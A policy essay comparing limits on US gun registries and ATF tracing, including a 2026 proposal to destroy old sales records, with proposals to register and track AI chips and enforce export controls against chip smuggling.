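The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bans a federal register of guns, owners or sales. During a criminal investigation, officials may still ask where a particular gun went, according to the text of the Act quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Congress Demands Answers From ATF Over Backdoor Gun Registry*. An agent who has a pistol can therefore look for its buyer, but can't start with a person and look up that person's guns. The ban keeps federal officials from having a list of the country's gun owners, but it also slows tracing. A search that could take seconds with a register now takes a week or more of calls to makers and shops.

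Since 2003, Congress has also attached conditions, known as the Tiahrt amendments, to ATF's funding. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, they limit how ATF may use and share trace data, require officials to destroy background-check records within 24 hours, and stop ATF from making dealers count their stock. They also keep trace data out of civil lawsuits and freedom-of-information releases.

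Police can still trace guns in their investigations, so the limits on releasing trace data mainly affect researchers, journalists and people who sue dealers. The limits may also have weakened deterrence, since the number of guns diverted from the Milwaukee store best known as a source of crime guns rose sharply after 2003. Destroying background-check records affects detectives more directly, because those records could show that one person had bought guns at several shops. Dealers' multiple-sale reports miss such purchases. Because dealers don't have to count their stock, missing guns can go unnoticed until ATF inspects the shop, which it does infrequently.

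These conditions protect dealers from public blame for guns they sold lawfully and keep the first buyer's name out of newspapers and lawsuits. Gun-rights supporters say ATF has broken them. In his opening statement at a May 2026 hearing, the chairman of a House Oversight subcommittee accused ATF of repeatedly sharing trace data illegally (House Oversight Committee, *Higgins Opens Hearing on Privacy Protections and the Second Amendment*). Legis1 reports that the gun industry has complained about data ATF released to USA Today and the gun-control group Brady.

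A separate rule, a permanent spending restriction, forbids ATF to retrieve the files of closed dealers electronically "by name or any personal identification code", as Schlangen quotes it. ATF held about 1.3 billion images of these records in June 2025, according to its notice in the Federal Register, and they include buyers' names and addresses. Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, said in 2024 that the agency pays to have the search function removed from its copy of Adobe Acrobat. The notice also rules out character recognition, so software can't find a serial number in the text of a page, and staff may have to read through a shop's files, although *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026) describes the images as searchable by serial number.

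Nearly half of all trace requests end in these files, so slow searches delay many traces. The rule also prevents some searches. If police suspect a woman of buying guns for a gang, ATF can't type in her name to see what she bought from shops that have since closed. For the same reason, an official can't look up a journalist or a political opponent.

### The 2026 proposal to destroy old records

Some gun-rights groups want ATF to destroy the records, because a ban on searching by name still leaves the federal government holding the names. From 1969, dealers had to keep sales records until they closed. ATF cut this to 20 years in 1985 and restored the original requirement in 2022. In May 2026 it proposed to let dealers destroy sales records after either 20 or 30 years, and to destroy most of its own files from closed dealers after the same period.

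According to the notice, ATF traced firearms to a buyer 464,325 times in fiscal 2024, and 414,405 of those traces used records less than 20 years old.

| Limit on keeping records | Traces within the limit | Traces beyond it | Share beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 414,405 | 49,920 | 10.8% |
| 25 years | 425,096 | 39,229 | 8.4% |
| 30 years | 434,948 | 29,377 | 6.3% |

Choosing 30 years instead of 20 would therefore have saved 20,543 traces, but the notice's text gives the gain as "almost 10,000". That matches the 9,852 traces that used records between 25 and 30 years old. ATF seems to have left out the 10,691 that used records between 20 and 25 years old, which makes the 30-year option look about half as useful as it is.

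Another mistake exaggerates the decline in the use of old records. One table lists 24,885 traces with records over 20 years old in fiscal 2025, half the number for 2024. The totals in the text imply 50,972 for fiscal 2025, while the difference between the totals for the first half of fiscal 2026 is exactly 24,885. The annual number has stayed between about 47,000 and 59,000 since 2015. The share of successful traces that used old records fell from 25 to 11 percent because police are tracing many more new guns.

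The immediate loss would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because ATF would count the 20 or 30 years for a closed dealer's records from the day it received them. If a shop sold a pistol in 1995 and closed in 2015, ATF could keep the record until at least 2035. Closed dealers' files supplied the records for 48,319 of the 2024 traces that used records over 20 years old, or nearly all of them. But the loss would grow, because a shop that is still open could shred its records from 1995 and would have nothing from that year to send ATF when it closed.

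Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) suggests a larger effect, of more than 67,000 guns a year. It applies 12.9 percent, the share of traced guns that were sold more than 20 years before recovery, to all trace requests. This estimate is too high because many requests do not lead to a buyer under any rule.

ATF justifies the proposal partly by what dealers spend on storing records, but it couldn't estimate the saving and expects a benefit of "unknown magnitude and number of beneficiaries". Only 17 percent of the businesses it counted have held a licence for 20 years or more, so most have no records old enough to destroy yet. NRA-ILA's *ATF Director Corrects Gun Control Advocates on Regulatory Reform* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argues that old records make poor leads because they show only the first retail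 buyer. It cites a federal survey in which 10.1 percent of prisoners who had a gun during their crime got it from a retail source. A trace can still help when a prisoner got the gun from someone who bought it in a shop, but it is less likely to help after 20 years and several owners.

Opponents can point to the 16,324 traces that failed between 2010 and 2021 because dealers had destroyed their records under the old 20-year rule. Of these, 1,013 concerned homicides or attempted homicides. Everytown also expects old records to become more useful. The United States made or imported 55.6 million guns in the 1990s but 150.6 million from 2012 to 2021, and sales records for the later guns will start to pass the 20-year mark in 2032. Everytown also cites the rifle from the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, which ATF traced through a closed dealer's files. That example is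 less relevant because the gunman's father bought the rifle in 2013, so neither limit would have affected the record.

ATF's other stated reason is fear of a registry. Lee, Frost and Mfume (2026), three House Democrats, connect the proposal to lobbying by Gun Owners of America. The group's senior vice president told a Senate committee that it had been working with the administration on the records. In his *Written Testimony* (Pratt, 2026), he calls for ATF to keep closed dealers' records for "ZERO years", which would end traces through those records.

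Public comments closed on 4 August 2026, and ATF's *Modernize* page still listed the rule as a proposal on 16 November. ATF may also need the National Archives to approve a new records schedule, because the current one requires it to keep images of closed dealers' records for at least 50 years, according to Everytown. If ATF adopts the rule, a later administration could restore the duty to keep records but could not recover those already destroyed. Since ATF can't say how much a 20-year or 30-year limit would save, the corrected figure of 20,543 traces is a good reason to prefer 30 years.

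### Whether registers lead to confiscation

People who want the records destroyed mostly fear what a future government might do with them. Parsons describes and rejects one version of this argument, that a register inevitably leads to mass confiscation. Its supporters usually cite historical cases.

New York City is probably the best American example of a gun registry later being used to enforce a ban. The city began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967 and banned many semi-automatic ones in 1991. Police then wrote to registered owners, telling them to surrender the banned guns, disable them or take them out of the city. Britain banned most handguns in 1997, after a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher in Dunblane. Police already had a record of each lawful owner's handguns, and owners handed in about 162,000 of them for compensation. In the gravest example, police in Nazi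 Germany used the previous government's records to help disarm Jews in 1938.

These cases don't show that registration inevitably leads to confiscation. Canadians still own registered handguns more than ninety years after registration began, and Americans still own registered machine guns. Governments have also taken guns without a full register. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997, although several states had not registered ordinary rifles, and New Zealand bought back more than 50,000 before its register opened. In Germany, the Nazi regime confiscated Jews' guns in 1938 because it had decided to persecute them, and in the same year it relaxed the gun laws for most other citizens.

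These replies don't answer a more modest version of the objection, that a register makes a ban easier to enforce. New Zealand's government couldn't tell how many banned rifles owners had kept, whereas New York's police knew which owners to write to. Parsons replies that four provisions of federal law already forbid a national register, but Congress could repeal them. Whether people have reason to want a government that can enforce a future ban depends on whether they would welcome the ban or think it unjust, so better evidence about diversion won't settle the disagreement.

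Records can also cause harm without any change in policy. In 2022 California's justice department accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. A burglar looking for guns could have used the list.

### Inferring who owns guns

All these limits rest on the assumption that a register exists only if officials build one. Schlangen, then a law student, argued in May 2026 that AI could produce the same knowledge from records the government already lawfully holds. Schlangen calls this "registry-equivalent knowledge" and distinguishes three abilities: estimating which guns a named person owns, listing the probable owners in an area, and predicting a particular gun's owner without the usual trace.

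Software could estimate what one person owns by matching a name and address across images of closed dealers' records and past trace requests. It could also list probable owners in a county by combining sales records with information about who lives there. Background-check patterns and reports of multiple sales could improve both guesses. These data are now in separate systems with separate rules, but a White House official said in 2025 that AI models would eventually take in all the government's data. Schlangen doesn't claim that any agency has tried to infer gun ownership this way.

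Software that read the 1.3 billion images and answered questions about named people would seem to break the existing spending restriction, however it worked. The law is less clear about a model that guessed likely gun owners from other records without using those images. Schlangen borrows the legal scholar Daniel Solove's principle that the law should treat inferred data like collected data. Applied to guns, this would forbid a list of probable owners, whatever its source.

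Such a list would also contain mistakes. Suppose 3,000 of a town's 10,000 adults own guns, and a model flags 90 percent of the owners but also 10 percent of the non-owners. It would list 2,700 owners and 700 people who have no gun. The list would be poor evidence in court, but it might be good enough for an official deciding which homes to visit.

Dettelbach's account suggests that ATF could search its images quite easily if the law allowed it, and current AI routinely reads scanned pages. This strengthens the case for destroying old records, because a later government could quickly lift a ban on searching but couldn't search records that no longer existed. However, destroying them would also prevent any traces that depend on them.

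### Secrecy and backdoors in chips

Chip owners also have information they want to keep private. A register would show how many chips a company has, where they are and when more arrived. A competitor could use this to guess when the company planned to train its next model. Lease records would reveal a cloud company's customers. A foreign company might also worry that American officials could watch what it does with its chips or switch them off.

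In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted statement offers no technical evidence of a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), and Nvidia says its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. But the claim about location tracking would become partly true if the Chip Security Act led Nvidia to add location checks to exported chips.

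Critics of the Act compare it to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip would have encrypted private calls, while the government kept keys that could unlock them. Security experts warned that criminals or spies might exploit the same access, and the government dropped the plan after a public backlash.

CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check based on timing would need only a software update, couldn't read the owner's data, and would work openly, whereas Clipper's algorithm was secret. The point about data is the strongest, because a signed reply to a random message reveals nothing about the model a chip is training. Avoiding new hardware is less reassuring, because a company that can add a location check through an update may be able to add something more intrusive the same way. Customers would therefore want to inspect each update before installing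 it.

CAIS Action Fund also says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The text it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. A company could still add one voluntarily, or another law could require it. An actual ban would better protect foreign customers who fear a remote shutdown.

### Letting companies hold the data

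In the design CAIS Action Fund describes, companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Officials would have no live feed and would learn nothing about most customers. American gun records are kept in a similar way, with dealers holding their own files while they remain in business.

The main weakness is that the company decides what counts as credible evidence. A gun dealer only has to answer ATF's questions, but a chip company would have to start the process itself, perhaps by reporting one of its best customers. Its interest in sales is a good reason not to rely on its judgement alone. A clear rule would help, such as a requirement to report any group of 50 chips that has been silent for 30 days without an explanation. Auditors could then check a random sample of unreported cases without copying the whole database.

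Companies would also need to separate location data from the other information they collect. According to CAIS Action Fund, chip operators already track each processor's power use and temperature, and power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. An investigator looking for missing chips doesn't need that information.

Deciding when to delete records should be easier for chips than for guns, because chips become obsolete much sooner. A register could delete an entry several years after a recycler destroys the chip, which would leave time for prosecutions without building a permanent archive.

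### Companies and personal hardware

Most of the strongest objections to gun registers are about individuals. A list of companies that own data-centre chips doesn't expose anyone's home to burglars, and American companies have no constitutional right to AI chips comparable to the right to own guns. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* makes this case for Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. The essay compares this to the rules for medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state.

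That comparison is only partly reassuring because, as the essay says, pharmacies also record each customer's prescription in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A chip register aimed mainly at businesses could likewise collect sensitive information about individuals if it listed everyone who rented a few processors.

A form of the confiscation objection also applies to Plan A, because the plan would eventually let either government halt the chips in any data centre that a company registers. Supporters want this ability in case AI becomes dangerous, but a register meant only to catch smugglers doesn't need it. Keeping the register legally separate from the power to halt chips would make it easier to judge each on its merits.

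The objections about individuals would return if a register covered personal hardware. Astral Codex Ten argues that this is a distant problem, since training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Plan A suggests that if consumer hardware production approached twice its current level, it could be limited through tradable permits, or the chips could be redesigned so that they can't train AI. The essay projects that production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

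A performance threshold could cover chips in people's homes sooner. The RTX 4090 gaming card already scores about a third as much as an H100 on the export rules' measure. If gaming cards' scores doubled every three years, they would overtake the H100 less than five years after the 4090's release. A threshold set at the H100's level would then cover gamers' computers without lawmakers voting to include them. Inspectors would need a way to check chips in private homes, and a leak of the register would show thieves where to find expensive cards. Lawmakers could prevent this automatic expansion by requiring a new law before the register covered any personal device.

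## Enforcement after a lead

A chip missing from a data centre or a gun found with the wrong person gives investigators a lead, but the trafficker loses nothing until someone acts on it. Police in Boston were already tracing every gun they recovered, but the share of new handguns among recovered guns fell only after police and ATF used the traces in a campaign against suppliers.

### What Boston did with its traces

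The campaign began in May 1996 as part of Operation Ceasefire. Investigators, who had mostly looked for guns coming from other states, began to pursue traffickers within Massachusetts too. They prioritised newly sold handguns, the models gang members preferred, and guns used by the most violent gangs. They also asked arrested gang members where their guns came from, and publicised successful prosecutions so that other suppliers would hear about them. About half of ATF's trafficking investigations in the campaign involved straw purchasers who bought from licensed dealers.

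Braga and Pierce (2005), in *Disrupting Illegal Firearms Markets in Boston*, concluded that focused enforcement guided by trace data can significantly reduce the supply of new handguns to criminals. Tracing alone doesn't explain the fall in supply in Boston, because the comparison cities also traced all their crime guns and saw no similar fall. Since the effect on violence was unclear, they recommended that cities also run programmes to reduce the demand for guns.

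### Fast and Furious

Investigators sometimes have a good reason to delay arresting a straw purchaser, who is easily replaced. Following the guns may lead them to whoever is paying for the purchases. ATF's Phoenix office tried this from late 2009 in Operation Fast and Furious, hoping to reach the leaders of a ring that supplied guns to Mexican drug cartels.

Gun dealers told the agents about suspicious customers, and some kept selling to those customers with ATF's encouragement. Agents often knew the serial numbers within days. They entered the numbers in a database that would alert them if police recovered and traced one of the guns. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the suspects had bought about 2,000 guns for roughly $1.5 million by January 2011, and agents had seized only about 100. Police later found hundreds of others in Mexico and the United States. Two were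 at the scene in Arizona where robbers killed a Border Patrol agent, Brian Terry, in December 2010. A man who was already an ATF suspect had bought them eleven months earlier.

The operation had better information than most gun investigations get. It failed because agents and prosecutors let the purchases continue while they built a larger case, and had no reliable way to get the guns back. An alert from the tracing system usually meant police had already found the gun at a crime scene.

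Officials watching a chip smuggler face a similar choice. Letting one shipment through might reveal the brokers and buyers behind it, and a few hundred smuggled chips are less immediately dangerous than a few hundred rifles. But once the chips are in China, American officials have almost no chance of recovering them. Investigators who want to follow a shipment should decide in advance where they will stop it.

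The trackers that American authorities have hidden in some server shipments make this easier. Agents need a warrant or the company's consent to track a private shipment, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Dell told Reuters it didn't know of any government trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it doesn't install secret ones.

With a tracker, agents could let a crate travel from Los Angeles to a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur, see who collects it, and ask Malaysian customs to seize it if it moves towards a port. Someone must monitor the signal, and local officers must be ready to act quickly. Otherwise the tracker will record the crate's arrival in Shenzhen, which is useful evidence for a trial but won't help recover the servers.

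### ATF's shift in 2025

One trace can expose a trafficking ring if investigators pursue it, as in a case that ProPublica describes. In 2021, a man in Connecticut was shot dead with a pistol that a shop in North Carolina had sold six days earlier. Investigators traced the pistol to the shop and obtained footage of the buyer making a phone call outside. The following spring, prosecutors charged four people. The ringleader, who had obtained more than 100 guns through straw purchasers, was sentenced to more than ten years. Michael Easley, the US attorney in charge, regularly searched trace data for guns with a short time-to-crime. He said that when prosecutors show interest in trafficking, agents bring them more cases.

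That interest seems to have weakened in 2025. ProPublica found that ATF's referrals to prosecutors for common trafficking charges fell by 15 percent from the year before, while the number that prosecutors declined rose by 30 percent. Including cases from other agencies, prosecutors still brought nearly as many gun-trafficking cases as in 2024, but a growing share used a 2022 conspiracy law that is especially useful against smuggling to Mexico. The change may therefore be partly a shift towards border cases and not just a general loss of interest.

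The government had also moved ATF agents to immigration work, though accounts differ on how many. Immigration records obtained by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, showed that nearly 1,800 of about 2,500 agents had taken part. Cekada told senators that no more than 100 did so at a time, and that they focused on people who were illegally armed. Both figures could be right if agents took turns. But 100 agents are only 4 percent of the total, so on Cekada's account their absence alone would hardly explain a 15 percent fall in referrals.

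ATF also lost about 125 of its roughly 800 inspectors to early retirement. Terrence Robinson, a former inspector in Baltimore, told ProPublica that he and his colleagues were told to spend at least six hours a week on immigration. He said he searched dealers' sales records for foreign-sounding names, which were then passed to the Department of Homeland Security. ATF wouldn't discuss details of such assignments. If Robinson's account is right, officials clearly used gun records for an unrelated purpose, and the work took time away from inspecting dealers.

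Any effect on crime guns will take years to appear. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* found a median of about 2.1 years between a California handgun's last known purchase and its recovery in a crime. For a quarter of the handguns, the gap was more than 4.2 years. If guns sold in mid-2025 follow the same pattern, half of those that police eventually recover will still be unrecovered in mid-2027, and a quarter in mid-2029. The fall in homicides in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether the new priorities are harmless. The fall in referrals doesn't prove that trafficking has grown either, since ATF may also have had fewer cases to find after the surge in gun sales of 2020 and 2021.

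### How many leads BIS can follow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has more leads than its agents can handle. According to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), its agents averaged 26 cases and another 19 leads each. An agent who works 220 days a year could spend about eight days on each case, with no time left for the leads. A location system that flagged thousands of chips for not reporting would mostly add to this backlog unless BIS also hired people to investigate them.

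The Trump administration has asked Congress for a large increase in BIS's budget for fiscal year 2027. Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the enforcement figures in testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), and Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement* gives the agency-wide totals.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency's budget | $235 million | $450 million |
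| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

BIS may not get all the money it requested. For fiscal 2026, it asked for $303 million and received $235 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a bill that would provide $414.2 million for 2027, which is less than BIS requested but about three-quarters more than it received for 2026.

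The overseas staff matter most for chips, because smugglers usually divert chips after they leave the United States. BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The 25 officials in Kessler's testimony suggest that the number has roughly doubled, unless he also counted other kinds of staff. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes a time when one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. With so few officers, a long investigation in Malaysia could leave nobody to check a warehouse in Thailand.

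More money won't immediately produce experienced investigators. GAO also found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and last did planning for the whole agency in 2016. An estimate of how many extra leads each proposed tracking measure would create would help BIS hire enough people to follow them up.

### When smuggling stops paying

A simple calculation shows how often officials would have to seize smuggled chips to make the trade unprofitable. Suppose a smuggler pays C for some servers and can resell them in China for r times as much. If p is the probability of losing the servers on the way, then:

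expected gain = (1 − p) × r × C − C

Smugglers break even on average when p = 1 − 1/r, where p is the share of shipments seized and r is the resale price divided by the maker's price. Epoch AI's range of resale prices runs from 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so smuggling is profitable until officials seize a third of shipments at the low end or half at the high end. For example, a smuggler who pays $10 million for chips and resells them for $15 million would gain $2 million on average if officials seized one shipment in five, and lose $1 million if they seized two in five.

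These thresholds are somewhat too high, because smugglers also pay for shipping, forged documents and brokers. But if seizures become more common, fewer people will smuggle, and Chinese buyers may offer more for the chips that still arrive. Enforcement would then reduce the number of smuggled chips without making the remaining trade unprofitable.

Penalties make each seizure more expensive, which lowers the threshold, the probability of being caught at which smuggling stops paying. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A BIS official called the fines too low to deter offenders, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. A smuggler who is caught may also lose access to suppliers and the profit from later shipments. The table shows the threshold if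 every seizure also brings the penalty.

| What the smuggler loses | Resale at 1.5C | Resale at 2C |
|---|---|---|
| The servers | 33% | 50% |
| The servers and a fine of 2C | 14% | 25% |
| The servers and the profit from three later shipments | 17% | 20% |

A fine has this effect only if the government can collect it. Hao Global had almost no assets, so the government could not have collected most of a fine set at twice the value of its orders. Large companies do pay. Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and cited a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Such penalties give established suppliers a strong reason to screen their customers but do little to deter the owner of a shell company.

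Prison is a more serious threat to that owner. Each violation of the export law carries up to 20 years, and prosecutors charged eleven people in four chip-smuggling cases between November 2025 and October 2026, according to Dennis. Few people would risk years in prison for an average gain of a few percent. But an organiser in Shenzhen is beyond the reach of American courts and can recruit another front man in Texas, much as a gun trafficker can find another straw purchaser.

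Losing access to suppliers would deter a smuggler only if it lasted. Someone who can register a new company next week and buy from the same distributor loses little. Suppliers therefore need to share the names of the people behind a banned company, not just the company's name.

### Why detection is not interception

Epoch AI's assumed detection rate, which has a median of about 25 percent, is the wrong value for p in this calculation. It is the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists eventually discover, often long after the smuggler has delivered them and been paid. Epoch AI leaves out cases in which it knows that the diversion failed, so the rate could be 25 percent even if officials had never seized a shipment.

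The variable p is the share of attempted shipments that officials stop, and nobody has published a good estimate of it. Detecting a shipment after it gets through still matters because it can lead to prison, fines or a loss of suppliers. But these consequences come later and depend on somebody bringing a case.

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors announced the indictment about ten months after the alleged deliveries to China in spring 2025. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment. The hold could stop further deliveries without waiting for prosecutors to prove a crime, but it couldn't bring back servers that had already shipped. If a chip is useful for four years, a buyer who has it for ten months before anyone is charged has used about a fifth of its life.

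### Acting without a prosecution

Chip makers and regulators can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires. The most direct step is to stop supplying a suspicious buyer. Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, but one supplier's refusal is not enough if others can still sell. The Entity List binds every exporter, but the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and listed it only in late 2026. A temporary hold while officials count the chips would be faster, and would do less harm to an honest buyer who can show that it still has them.

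Makers could also refuse repairs, technical support and software updates for chips that are not where they should be. This is much milder than a kill switch because the chip keeps working. It would make smuggled chips less attractive and so lower their resale price. If the price fell from 1.5C to 1.3C, officials would have to seize 23 percent of shipments instead of 33 percent to make smuggling unprofitable. The effect may be smaller in practice, since buyers on the grey market already expect to go without a warranty, independent shops repair their chips, and someone with a lawful chip can download an update and pass it on. Makers would also need an appeals process for people who had unknowingly bought a diverted chip.

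Paying whistleblowers could help officials learn about a shipment before it leaves. Large-scale smuggling usually involves employees, drivers and accountants who know something is wrong. If ten people know, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. If the government had recovered the $50 million that Hsu received from China, a reward at those rates would have been $5 million to $15 million. But a percentage of the fine would be worth little when a shell company has already sent its money abroad. BIS could instead offer a fixed sum for each chip officials recover, which would also reward early reporting.

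Voluntary tips from sellers are valuable too, and officials can easily discourage them. Daryl McCormick, who led ATF's work in Ohio until 2025, told ProPublica that the gun industry is one of the best sources of information about trafficking, and that dealers report less when relations with ATF are poor. Some of his colleagues worried that the zero-tolerance policy would discourage reporting. Chip distributors may likewise hesitate to report a customer if they expect a fine for selling to it. BIS could promise lower penalties to sellers who come forward before it contacts them, while keeping the full penalty for those who knew and said nothing.
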